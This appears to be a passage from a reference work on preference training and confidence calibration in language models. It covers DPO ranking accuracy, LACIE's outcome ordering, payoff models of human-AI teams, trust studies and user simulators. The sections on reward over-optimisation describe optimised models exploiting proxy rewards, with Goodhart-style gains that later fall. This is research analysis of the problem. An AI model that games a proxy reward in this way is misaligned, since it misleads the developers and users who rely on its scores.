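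Random guessing would score 50%, but these accuracies slightly understate how well the models rank answers. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long answers tend to have low probabilities, and preferred answers are usually longer. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for length, the accuracies rose to 53% or 54%. They also calculated the accuracy that perfect training on true human preferences would have achieved from the same starting models. The median over a range of values of $\beta$ was 73% to 98% with the length adjustment and 93% to 99% without it, depending on the model.

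Much of the shortfall comes from the starting model. DPO's loss on a pair falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the dispreferred one, even if it remains the less likely of the two. Let $c$ be the logarithm of the ratio of the dispreferred answer's probability to the preferred answer's under the starting model. Chen and colleagues proved that the ranking becomes correct only when the loss on that pair falls to $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$ or below.

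Suppose $c$ is 10, which makes the worse answer about 22,000 times as likely as the better one. Ten words in the better answer that are each a bit over a third as likely as those in the worse answer are enough to produce this ratio. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss then has to fall from 0.69 to 0.31 before the ranking changes. If $c$ is 30, it has to fall below 0.05. The loss can therefore fall a great deal while the worse answer stays more likely.

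Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on human preference data with DPO. By the time the loss on held-out pairs reached its lowest point, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the model initially ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement came from widening the margin in pairs it already ranked correctly.

Those models date from 2023 and 2024. Gopalan and colleagues later trained Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-0.6B with DPO and tested them on RewardBench 2, a set of prompts with chosen and rejected answers. When the training pairs came from the same benchmark, accuracy on the remaining pairs rose by between 55% and 77% relative to the starting model. When they came from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, the change ranged from an 8% fall to a 14% rise. These are relative changes, not final accuracies, so they don't establish that the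 newer models rank most pairs correctly. They do suggest that preferences learned on one kind of prompt carry over poorly to others.

*Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) proves that pushing the DPO loss towards its minimum need not reduce the number of wrongly ranked pairs. The proof uses a pair of answers to which every available model gives almost the same score. A model that scores the two equally then has nearly the lowest possible loss, even though it hasn't learned which answer is better.

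This is a worst case. Mohri and Zhong have near-synonyms in mind, and ranking those wrongly would usually do little harm. But "take 10 mg" and "take 100 mg" are also nearly the same text. If a model scores them almost alike, a small error could put a dangerous answer first.

### Objective mismatch

Even perfect ranking accuracy wouldn't guarantee good answers, because it is measured on fixed pairs of texts, whereas users read what the model writes. The win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the model's own answers to another model's, measures answer quality more directly. Chen and colleagues tracked both measures while training Pythia 2.8B, with GPT-4 as the judge. Both rose at first. Later the win rate fell, even though ranking accuracy was still rising and the loss on held-out pairs was still falling.

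The general name for this problem is objective mismatch. Lambert and his colleagues described it in 2020 for systems that learn to predict what their actions will do and then use those predictions to plan. Such a system can act worse even as its predictions improve overall, for instance if they improve in situations that hardly matter and get worse in the few that do.

In 2023 Lambert and Roberto Calandra applied the idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model can become better at picking preferred answers without producing a better language model. Developers often judge the reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, which Lambert calls "a proxy for a proxy".

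LACIE has a longer chain of proxies. Training reduces the DPO loss on preference pairs. The hope is that this changes which replies the model writes, that the new replies lead a simulated listener to better decisions, that people decide as the listener does, and that those decisions are worth more to them. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested every link except the last, for which they relied on their own scoring table.

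### Gold and proxy experiments

Measuring a mismatch against real human preferences is expensive because it takes a very large number of human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a model in place of the humans. They defined the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and then trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels.

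The proxies learned from labels that showed which answer had the higher gold score, but not by how much. Gao and colleagues then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. They used either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is chosen. A larger $n$ means stronger optimisation.

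The proxy score went on rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. This is over-optimisation, an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by $d$, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original. For best-of-$n$, the change in gold score closely followed

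$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back at zero at $d = a/b$. Going twice as far as the peak, on this scale, would therefore lose the entire gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then checked it successfully with values up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$.

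The fall in the gold score means that strong optimisation finds answers that the proxy systematically overrates. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, stronger optimisation would bring smaller gains than expected, but the gold score would still rise. Penalising movement away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

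DPO has no separate reward model, but it can over-optimise too. According to the review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), Rafailov and colleagues showed this in a follow-up to their original DPO paper, where performance sometimes began to decline before the model had completed one pass through the training data. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes DPO's implicit reward diverging from what people want as the model moves further from its starting point.

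*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for how DPO can lower the probabilities of both answers in a pair and shift that probability to answers that no pair covers. Near the start of training, part of the DPO loss behaves like a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, but only if the answers in the pairs come from the model in its current state. DPO normally uses a fixed set of answers collected before training, so the penalty weakens as the model changes.

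In a small example with four possible actions, Nguyen and colleagues compared the direction of this built-in restraint with that of a true penalty. The two directions nearly matched when $\beta$ was large, but they diverged as $\beta$ shrank and could even oppose each other. Nguyen and colleagues restored the match by giving more weight to pairs that the current model is likely to produce. In their experiments with language models, this weighting reduced over-optimisation, especially when $\beta$ was small.

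This may help explain why Mistral-7B abstained so often after LACIE training, which also used a fixed set of replies, none of them abstentions. Alternatively, the model may have learned to sound unsure and extended this to abstaining. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 pairs labelled by a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. For each proxy, they looked for the highest gold score that any amount of optimisation could reach. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. On that curve, going from 30,000 to 300,000 pairs raises the peak about 90% as much as going from 3,000 to 30,000, but takes ten times as many new labels.

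For the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fitted about as well as its square root, but growth is slow under either formula. The trend also held when Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of the labels. Their theory implies that the divergence developers allow between the trained model and the original should grow only with the logarithm of the number of pairs. However, they tested best-of-$n$ sampling and a mathematical reweighting of sampled answers, and they name actual training and human preferences as next steps.

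In all these gold experiments, the labels come from the gold reward itself. The proxy is wrong because it is a limited model trained on limited data, and more pairs bring it closer to the gold reward. If the ordering itself is mistaken, though, each new label repeats the mistake. To study this in the same way, researchers could take a particular user's payoffs as the gold utility, label the pairs with LACIE's ordering, and plot both scores as training proceeds. If that user loses more from a false reject than from a false accept, the two scores could separate early, and collecting more pairs wouldn't close the gap.

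## When would a user rank the same outcomes differently?

In the LACIE human study, a player who rejected an answer collected the points and moved on. Outside a trivia game, someone who rejects an answer usually still has to do the task. Rejecting suits people who can do the task well and quickly, but not those who can't, so two users can rank the four outcomes differently even if they dislike mistakes equally.

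Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, built a model of this choice. A person receives a recommendation and either accepts it or does the task alone. A right result is worth 1 and a wrong one costs $w$. Doing the task alone takes effort $e$ and gives a right result with probability $h$. (The paper writes $\beta$, $\lambda$ and $a$ for $w$, $e$ and $h$.)

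| | Right result | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the model's answer | $1$ | $-w$ |
| Reject it and do the task alone | $1-e$ | $-w-e$ |

People who reject an answer don't yet know which result they will get, so the value of rejecting is an average over the bottom row:

$$s = h(1-e) + (1-h)(-w-e) = h - w(1-h) - e$$

If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, accepting it pays $p - w(1-p)$ on average. A rational user accepts when this is at least $s$, which means when

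$$p \;\ge\; \frac{s+w}{1+w} \;=\; h - \frac{e}{1+w}$$

The form on the right is easier to interpret. The model's answer must be at least as likely to be right as the user's own would be, minus an allowance for the effort it saves. This allowance shrinks as mistakes become more serious. With $e = 0.5$ and $w = 1$, a user who would be right 80% of the time alone should accept any answer that is at least 55% likely to be right.

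Bansal and colleagues assume that the user makes this calculation correctly, takes the model's stated confidence at face value and is equally accurate on every task. They also assume that $w$ is at least 1.

### Training a classifier for the team

In this model of the team, the AI's accuracy doesn't matter on cases where the user rejects its advice. Bansal and colleagues therefore proposed giving up some accuracy on those cases to get more right answers that the user can accept. They tested the idea on classifiers that choose between two labels, not on language models. Two of their datasets were synthetic and four were real, covering credit risk (FICO), credit lending (German), reoffending and deaths in hospital (MIMIC).

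For each dataset they trained one classifier with the standard log-loss, which rewards putting high probability on the right label, and another to maximise the team's expected payoff. The simulated user was always right when working alone ($h = 1$), with $e = 0.5$ and $w = 1$. Rejecting an answer therefore had a payoff of 0.5, and the user accepted when the classifier's confidence was at least 0.75. The table shows how the team-trained linear classifier differed from the log-loss one.

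| Dataset | Accuracy | Expected payoff | Realised payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario1 (synthetic) | −0.165 | +0.102 | +0.061 |
| Moons (synthetic) | −0.020 | +0.079 | −0.006 |
| MIMIC | −0.004 | +0.066 | −0.035 |
| Reoffending | −0.170 | +0.015 | −0.020 |
| FICO | −0.247 | +0.013 | −0.075 |
| German credit | −0.015 | 0 | −0.019 |

The expected payoff uses the probability that the classifier gave to the true label as the chance that an accepted answer is right. The realised payoff scores each accepted answer as right or wrong. Training for the team usually raised the expected payoff, by up to a tenth of the value of a right result per case. But the realised payoff fell on all four real datasets, and did so again when Bansal and colleagues replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network.

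On the FICO dataset, expected and realised payoffs ranked two classifiers differently. The team-trained classifier learned to make low-confidence predictions on every case, so the user did every case alone and earned 0.5. This was more than the log-loss classifier's expected payoff of 0.487 but less than its realised payoff of 0.575, so the user was better off in practice with the log-loss classifier, which was also more accurate.

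Poor optimisation doesn't fully explain the mismatch. Bansal and colleagues reduced the real datasets to two features each and searched exhaustively for the best linear classifier. Maximising expected payoff raised the realised payoff on only one of the six datasets, while searching directly for the highest realised payoff raised it on four.

The gains in expected payoff also depended on the user. When $h$ fell from 1 to 0.8, the gain on FICO grew from 0.013 to 0.133. When $w$ rose from 1 to 5, the gain on MIMIC disappeared, while the gain on German credit rose from zero to 0.118.

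The Scenario1 results support the claim in the paper's title, since a less accurate classifier produced a better team by both measures. The evidence that this kind of training helps on real problems is weak, and the experiments had no human participants. But the payoff model doesn't depend on the training method, so we can use it to examine LACIE's ordering.

### Three users

This example uses three people with invented payoffs. A is a pharmacist checking a dose, who could look it up quickly and would nearly always get it right. B is a quiz contestant who has to give an answer and has a rough idea of the subject. C is a traveller who has to choose a platform from a notice in a language they can't read.

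| User | $w$ | $h$ | $e$ | $s$ | Accepts when $p$ is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.88 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.20 |
| C | 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | −1.1 | any value |

C's threshold is −0.05, so C should accept every answer. Even accepting an answer that is certain to be wrong, with a utility of −1, is better than C's own attempt, which averages −1.1 because C would almost certainly fail and waste effort as well.

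LACIE's simulated listener accepted replies that scored above a fixed cutoff of 0.66. The score measured how sure a reply sounded, not how likely it was to be right. Suppose training worked so well that the two matched. Accepting an answer instead of rejecting it gains a user $(1+w)(p-t)$, where $t$ is the user's threshold. If A followed the 0.66 rule and accepted an answer with a 75% chance of being right, A would lose 0.65 compared with looking up the dose. If B and C followed it and rejected an answer with a 50% chance of being right, B would lose 0.6 and C would lose 1.1.

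A well-calibrated model could still serve all three users, as long as each could tell from the wording how likely an answer was to be right. A needs to distinguish an 80% chance from a 95% chance, and B needs to distinguish 10% from 30%. But LACIE's training data only sorted replies into accepted and rejected, and Liu and Cohan's results suggest that models' hedges don't reliably separate mild doubt from serious doubt.

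### The ordering against payoffs

The comparison that follows is this reference's own derivation. Neither Bansal and colleagues nor Stengel-Eskin and colleagues make it.

LACIE's ordering starts with a tie between a right answer that the listener accepts and a wrong answer that the listener rejects. In the payoff model, the accepted right answer is worth 1 and the rejection is worth $s$, so they tie only if $s = 1$, which requires $h = 1$ and $e = 0$. Those values describe someone who can always get the right result without effort and has no use for the model's answers. For everyone else, the accepted right answer is worth more, by 0.6 for A, 1.6 for B and 2.1 for C.

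The ordering also places rejecting a wrong answer above rejecting a right one. In both cases, the user sets the answer aside and does the task alone. If $h$ doesn't depend on the model's answer, both outcomes are therefore worth $s$ to the user, and their payoffs give no reason to rank one above the other.

The last step places rejecting a right answer above accepting a wrong one. This holds when $s > -w$, or equivalently when $h > e/(1+w)$. It's true for A and B but not for C, who prefers a wrong answer to a failed attempt.

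Given these results, A and B would agree with four of LACIE's five kinds of preference pair and be indifferent to the fifth, in which both replies sound unsure and training favours the wrong one. C would also reverse the two kinds that prefer a rejected answer to an accepted wrong one. All three would add a sixth kind that prefers a confident right answer to a hesitant wrong one, which LACIE excludes because it treats the two as tied. B therefore disagrees with LACIE less about which reply should win a pair than about how much each mistake should count.

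In practice $h$ may well depend on whether the model's answer is right. Questions that the model gets right tend to be easier, so the user is probably more likely to get them right too. A rejected answer can also act as a hint, which helps more if the answer is right. Suppose A is right alone 95% of the time when the model is right and 75% of the time when it is wrong. Rejecting is then worth 0.65 to A in the first case and −0.35 in the second, which is the opposite of LACIE's order.

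LACIE's order would make sense for a person who does better on exactly the questions the model gets wrong. Some designers aim for this kind of team by training models to be accurate where people are weak. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) describes this as a dominant approach in research on human-AI collaboration.

### The ordering as a ranking of regret

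The ordering makes much more sense as a ranking of decisions than of results. The regret of a choice is the difference between the value of its outcome and the value the best available choice would have produced, given how things turned out. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) uses this standard definition to discuss decisions where the evidence leaves several theories open.

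Suppose that rejecting a wrong answer is better than accepting it, so that $s > -w$. Accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one are then the best available choices, and both have zero regret. That explains LACIE's tie. Rejecting a right answer gives up 1 and receives $s$, so its regret is $1-s$. Accepting a wrong answer gives up $s$ and receives $-w$, so its regret is $s+w$. LACIE's ordering matches the regrets when false rejects have the smaller regret:

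$$1-s < s+w \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s > \frac{1-w}{2} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{s+w}{1+w} > \frac{1}{2}$$

The last expression contains the user's acceptance threshold, so LACIE's ordering ranks outcomes correctly by regret unless the user should accept some answers that are more likely wrong than right.

| Regret | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, accepted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
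| Wrong answer, rejected | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Right answer, rejected | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Wrong answer, accepted | 4.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

A's regrets follow LACIE's ordering, while B regrets a false reject four times as much as a false accept. C has no regret about accepting a wrong answer, because C had no better option.

This is awkward for LACIE, because the method assumes a listener who doesn't know the answer. The threshold, $h - e/(1+w)$, can exceed one half only if $h$ does, so the ordering is least likely to fit the regrets of the people who most need the model.

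However, they may also be able to drop the question. In Bansal and colleagues' model, everyone who rejects an answer has to finish the task, but someone who is merely curious about a film can give up, with a payoff of about zero. With $s = 0$, the regrets are 1 for a false reject and $w$ for a false accept, so the ordering is right whenever being misled hurts more than a right answer helps. If B and C could drop the question, the two mistakes would be equally bad for them.

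Regret also has the drawback of judging a decision by information the user didn't have. If A rejects an answer that is 80% likely to be right, A has chosen well, even if the decision ends up in the false-reject cell. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a similar objection to studies that define appropriate reliance as accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. They compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information, and measure errors by the payoff lost. By this measure, an error matters little if the person and the model were about equally likely to be right.

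Their method splits the lost payoff into two parts. Reliance loss comes from accepting too much or too little of the model's advice overall, and discrimination loss comes from accepting the wrong pieces of it. LACIE's higher AUROC should reduce discrimination loss. But a listener whose threshold doesn't suit the user would still cause reliance loss, however well the model's tone separated right answers from wrong ones.

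### What the four outcomes leave out

Users can do more than accept an answer or start from scratch. They can also check it. In Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, a worker who hands a task to an AI system chooses how much effort to spend on checking, and redoes the task after finding an error. Let $k$ be the cost of the check and $d$ the chance that it exposes a wrong answer. Translated into the symbols used here, checking beats accepting blindly when

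$$(1-p)\,d\,(s+w) > k$$

The left-hand side is the chance that the answer is wrong and the check exposes the error, multiplied by the regret of accepting a wrong answer. Suppose a check lowers A's utility by 0.05 and exposes 80% of wrong answers. A should then check every answer that has between about a 63% and 99% chance of being right, reject those below this range and accept those above it without checking. If A couldn't check, A would reject everything below 88%. An answer that sounds 75% certain is therefore useful to A, but only if A checks it. C should never check, because C couldn't do anything better after finding an error.

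This calculation uses Huang and colleagues' assumption that checking never leads anyone to reject a right answer. They also show that a small difference in people's ability to spot errors can change their best choice from checking an answer to accepting it unchecked. According to *Alignment Debt* (2025), checking is also harder or more expensive for people with unreliable connections, expensive mobile data or no access to paywalled sources.

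Tone matters to users for reasons other than acceptance, as the trained model's "Duh" about Pearl Harbor showed. Longer answers also take more time to read. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues coded 100 examples by hand and found that the trained model added details more often than the original and gave fewer concise answers. Users may welcome details in a right answer, but the ordering leaves out the time it takes to read them.

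A mistake can also affect how people treat later answers. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues measured this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). Participants saw a simulated AI system's answer and its confidence, bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right, and then learned the result. The control group saw 60 answers with informative confidence scores. In a second group, answers 11 to 15 were wrong but had high confidence scores, and in a third group they were right but had low scores.

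Afterwards the control group earned 5.2 cents per answer. Participants who had seen confident wrong answers earned 4.0 cents, and those who had seen unconfident right answers earned 4.2. Over the remaining 45 answers, they lost about 11 cents for each confident wrong answer they had seen and 9 cents for each unconfident right one. Both losses are close to the maximum stake on a single bet, so a misleading answer can lose a user as much money later as it does immediately.

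This result weakly supports treating false accepts as worse, as LACIE does. The comparison is also imperfect because one group saw five wrong answers in a row and the other saw five right ones, which gave them different evidence about the system's accuracy.

People can lose trust in this way only if they find out they were misled. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss five reasoning questions with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to trust helpful assistants 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without this feedback, an assistant that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. C will notice when the train goes to the wrong city,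 but someone who asks about history may never discover that the answer was wrong. A false accept may not reduce their trust, and they may go on accepting wrong answers.

Right answers can also reduce trust. Amin and colleagues extend Bansal and colleagues' work with a model in which people keep their own judgement when they feel sure and follow the AI system with probability $r$ when they feel unsure. They set $r$ to 1 minus the share of cases in which the system contradicts people who feel sure. If it contradicts them 20% of the time, they follow its advice in 80% of the cases where they feel unsure. A right answer that contradicts a confident but mistaken person therefore makes that person less likely to accept help later.

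Amin and colleagues propose switching between two models, one trained to agree with people where they feel sure and one trained to be accurate where they don't. In tests based on real data about people's accuracy and confidence, switching raised team accuracy by up to 9% over a standard model and 6% over a single model trained for the team. But they simulated the decisions using their formula for trust, so the gains depend on whether people behave as the formula assumes.

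Learning changes $h$. B and C differ only in $h$, so if C practised until $h$ reached 0.3, C's payoff from working alone would rise from −1.1 to −0.6, the same as B's. Some of the effort that the model subtracts from a user's payoff therefore raises later payoffs, and accepting every answer could prevent C from making that effort.

In a randomised experiment with 354 people, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) gave one group an assistant that already had the solutions to a set of fraction problems. After the assistant was removed, this group performed worse than the control group and gave up more readily. A logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), found that people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, although they had chosen whether to ask.

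Other studies have had mixed results. The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one in which software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz. In another, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Those gains were mostly among people who asked for explanations, while people who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when they lost access. Designers therefore can't add a fixed learning effect for accepting an answer to the table, because much seems to depend on what people ask for.

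### The case for a cautious default

Designers of a general assistant usually don't know whether they are serving A, B or C. One rule for such cases is minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes its use when an automated system has to decide for a user but has only bounds on the user's payoffs.

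Among these three users, the largest regret from accepting is 4.4, when A accepts a wrong answer, and the largest from rejecting is 2.1, when C rejects a right one. Rejecting is therefore the better choice under minimax regret, which is consistent with LACIE's ranking of a false accept as the worst outcome.

If the designers also know the probability $p$ that an answer is right, they can calculate a single threshold for everyone. Accepting lowers A's average payoff by up to $4.4 - 5p$ compared with rejecting, and rejecting lowers C's by $2p + 0.1$ compared with accepting. These losses are equal at a threshold of about $p = 0.61$. This happens to be close to LACIE's 0.66, but the payoffs are invented and a more extreme user would change the threshold. If the designers instead expected equal numbers of A, B and C and maximised the users' average payoff, the threshold would be 0.52.

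Both calculations assume that a right result is worth the same to everyone. If catching the right train mattered ten times as much to C as getting the right dose does to A, C's largest regret would be 21 on A's scale, and accepting would be the minimax-regret choice.

Another, more practical argument for caution is that people who reject a right answer know their question is still open and can ask again or look elsewhere, whereas people who accept a wrong answer usually stop looking. The payoff model omits this difference because it allows only one attempt. False rejects are therefore less harmful than the figures for B and C suggest, at least when there is time for another try.

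The case for caution is weaker when designers know who will use the model. Most users of a translation app for travellers are probably closer to C than to A. They are very bad at guessing translations, and a hesitant answer would make some of them reject a right translation and guess for themselves.

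## Does a simulated listener react as real users do?

An answer's place in LACIE's ordering depends on the listener. Suppose a model gives two replies to the Pfeiffer question, "I think it's *Dangerous Minds*" and "I think it's *I'm Your Woman*". If the listener rejects both, the wrong reply is preferred, because the ordering ranks rejecting a wrong answer (a true reject) above rejecting a right one (a false reject). If the listener accepts both, the right reply is preferred, so the pair's label reverses even though the replies and the ordering are the same.

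Flips like this may have been common in the LACIE data. The median cutoff made the simulated listener accept about half of the training replies. The workers in the human study accepted 63 of the base model's 79 replies (80%). If people accepted the training replies at the same rate, they would disagree with the simulated listener on at least 30% of them. This estimate is rough because only five workers made those decisions.

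### What the simulated listener leaves out

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues replaced the short answer in each reply with a placeholder before giving the reply to LACIE's listener. Real users see the answer, and they may know enough to find it plausible or odd. For example, someone who has forgotten the song might still remember that Michelle Pfeiffer was in *Dangerous Minds*. The human study provides little evidence about the effect of such knowledge, because it excluded replies to questions whose answers the workers knew.

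Whether confidence signals help people can also depend on what they already know. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes a 2020 experiment in which Zhang, Liao and Bellamy showed people a model's confidence scores. People followed confident advice more often than unconfident advice, but their decisions didn't improve, because they also struggled with the cases where the model was unsure. In the payoff model's terms, *h* was low where *p* was low, so people gained little by rejecting the advice.

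Real users' reactions also depend on their experience with a model. The simulated listener judges each reply with no memory of earlier ones, whereas the bettors in Dhuliawala and colleagues' study changed their behaviour after five misleading answers. In a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin, also described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, a model's stated confidence influenced what people believed about its answers, but the accuracy they had observed more strongly affected whether they accepted those answers.

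A language model can judge 100,000 replies without tiring, but people run out of patience in ways that are hard to simulate. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), the simulated users followed a simple rule for impatience. Human participants answered fewer of the trained assistant's questions, a behaviour the rule was not designed to capture. The researchers guess that people stop answering once they feel they have nothing important left to say.

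The simulated listener has nothing at stake either. In the payoff model, the pharmacist should accept an answer only if it is at least 88% likely to be right, while the quiz contestant should accept anything above 20%. LACIE applied the same cutoff to every question. Researchers could tell the listener in its prompt that a mistake would be serious, but they would have to run tests with pharmacists to find out whether the model then becomes as cautious as a pharmacist.

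Finally, LACIE's listener could only accept or reject, and had no way to check an answer or ask a follow-up question.

### How people read hedges

A listener that judges only tone still has to read hedges as people do, and people don't all read them the same way. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, asked crowd workers to rate how confident an answer sounded, from 0 to 100, whether or not it was correct. They collected five ratings for each of 10,000 answers written by language models. Here are four of their examples:

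| Sentence | Five ratings |
|---|---|
| "I'm positive that the founding year of Pajarito, Boyacá, is 1853." | 85, 88, 90, 92, 95 |
| "The general consensus is that Cómbita's founding year is 1586." | 60, 65, 70, 75, 80 |
| "I would say Zerxus is 6 feet in height." | 55, 60, 62, 65, 70 |
| "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021." | 45, 50, 55, 60, 65 |

The ratings for a single sentence differ by 10 to 20 points. If these raters all accepted anything they scored at 66 or above, three would accept the sentence about Cómbita and two would reject it. If the year in that sentence were wrong, the three acceptances would be false accepts, the worst outcome in LACIE's ordering, and the two rejections would be true rejects, one of the two best.

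Ordinary readers probably disagree more than this. The instructions gave workers sample scores, such as 60 for a sentence with "I believe" and 30 for one with "might have been". Tao and colleagues then kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average for each intended level of confidence, which left 12,762 of the 50,000. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, like a score of 100 for a refusal to answer. But the filter would also have removed ratings from a careful reader with an unusual sense of "probably". The researchers think that 30% and 70% could both be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple", although they give this as an illustration and did not measure the range.

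Tao and colleagues also had language models score a sentence's confidence from its tone alone, a task close to that of LACIE's listener. GPT-5's scores typically differed from the average human rating by about 13.5 points, and GPT-4o-mini's by about 19. (These are square roots of the reported mean squared errors.) Training on human ratings helped more on this task than using a stronger model, since a far smaller model trained on them was off by only about 7 points.

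### Tone, content and checking in a puzzle

The experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* separates the effect of tone from other reasons to accept an answer. It uses a puzzle in which a human Helper describes a piece and an AI Worker, here GPT-4.1, has to find it among 24 similar ones. The Helper normally can't see the Worker's board. The researchers showed 210 people recorded conversations from the Helper's side and asked how they would respond to the Worker's latest move. They could accept it, undo it, ask the Worker to explain or verify, or give a more specific instruction.

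Each participant saw one of five versions:

| What the participant saw | How sure the Worker sounded (0–100) | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 85.5 | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a description of the chosen piece | 85.7 | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges placed by an oracle | 58.5 | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 56.6 | 60% | 50% |
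| Original message, with the Worker's board visible | 83.3 | 65% | 30% |

Participants who saw only the original message couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Adding a description of the piece cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points, although the Worker's expressed confidence stayed the same. A simulated listener given a placeholder instead of the answer would not show this effect.

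Participants who could see the board accepted wrong moves less often, by 48 percentage points, again with no significant change in how sure the Worker sounded. So the chance to check can matter more than tone. These participants also accepted fewer right moves, 65% against 79% without the board, which casts some doubt on Huang and colleagues' assumption that checking never makes anyone reject a right answer.

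The two kinds of hedge used the same wording and made the Worker sound about equally unsure, but they fell on different moves. The oracle hedges, placed using the researchers' own answer key, fell on about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. The other hedges fell on moves where the model had spread its belief over many pieces. About 69% of those moves were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves in the study, so these hedges were placed little better than at random.

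Participants were less likely to accept a move when it came with a hedge, whether the move was right or wrong. When hedges were based on the model's own uncertainty, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% for hedged wrong moves and from 87% to 49% for the 13 hedged right moves. LACIE's listener is a fair stand-in for people in this respect, since it also responds to an unsure tone without knowing whether the answer is right.

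The hedges may also have changed how participants read the other moves. In the oracle version, they accepted 37% of the wrong moves that carried no hedge, compared with 51% when they saw the same moves in the version without hedges. With the model's own hedges, acceptance of unhedged wrong moves rose slightly, from 56% in the version without hedges to 62%. Perhaps some participants became warier of every move, and others took the absence of a hedge as a sign that the move was safe. The differences are small and could be due to chance, but a listener that judges replies one at a time couldn't produce either pattern.

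All of these results come from participants judging recorded moves. Their choices had no effect on the puzzle, so the study doesn't show what people do when a mistake has consequences for them.

### 451 customers and 31 simulators

τ-bench tests customer-service agents, usually with a language model playing a customer who has a request about a flight or a retail order. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer instead, across 165 tasks with three people per task. They compared the results with those from 31 language models playing the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

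To measure how closely a simulator resembles people, they created the User-Sim Index. It is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them compare behaviour: communication style, how the customer shares information, how they ask for and express clarity, and how they react when things go wrong. Each combines several rates, such as the share of messages with polite words. If the simulator's rate is $M$ and the human rate is $H$, the score for that behaviour is

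$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7. The fifth part of the index compares how often the agent succeeds with the simulator and with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares the simulator's ratings of the agent afterwards with people's ratings.

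The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5, and outside the GPT family, more capable models were not reliably better simulators. The index, which even counts dashes, weights its components equally, although some matter much more than others to an accept-or-reject decision. A score of 76 therefore doesn't mean there is a 76% chance that the simulator decides as a person would.

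When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, one human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o, simulating the customer, wrote "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273." The person took eight turns to return an air purifier, and the simulator took three. Simulated customers also complained less when the agent made a mistake, and often politely suggested trying something else.

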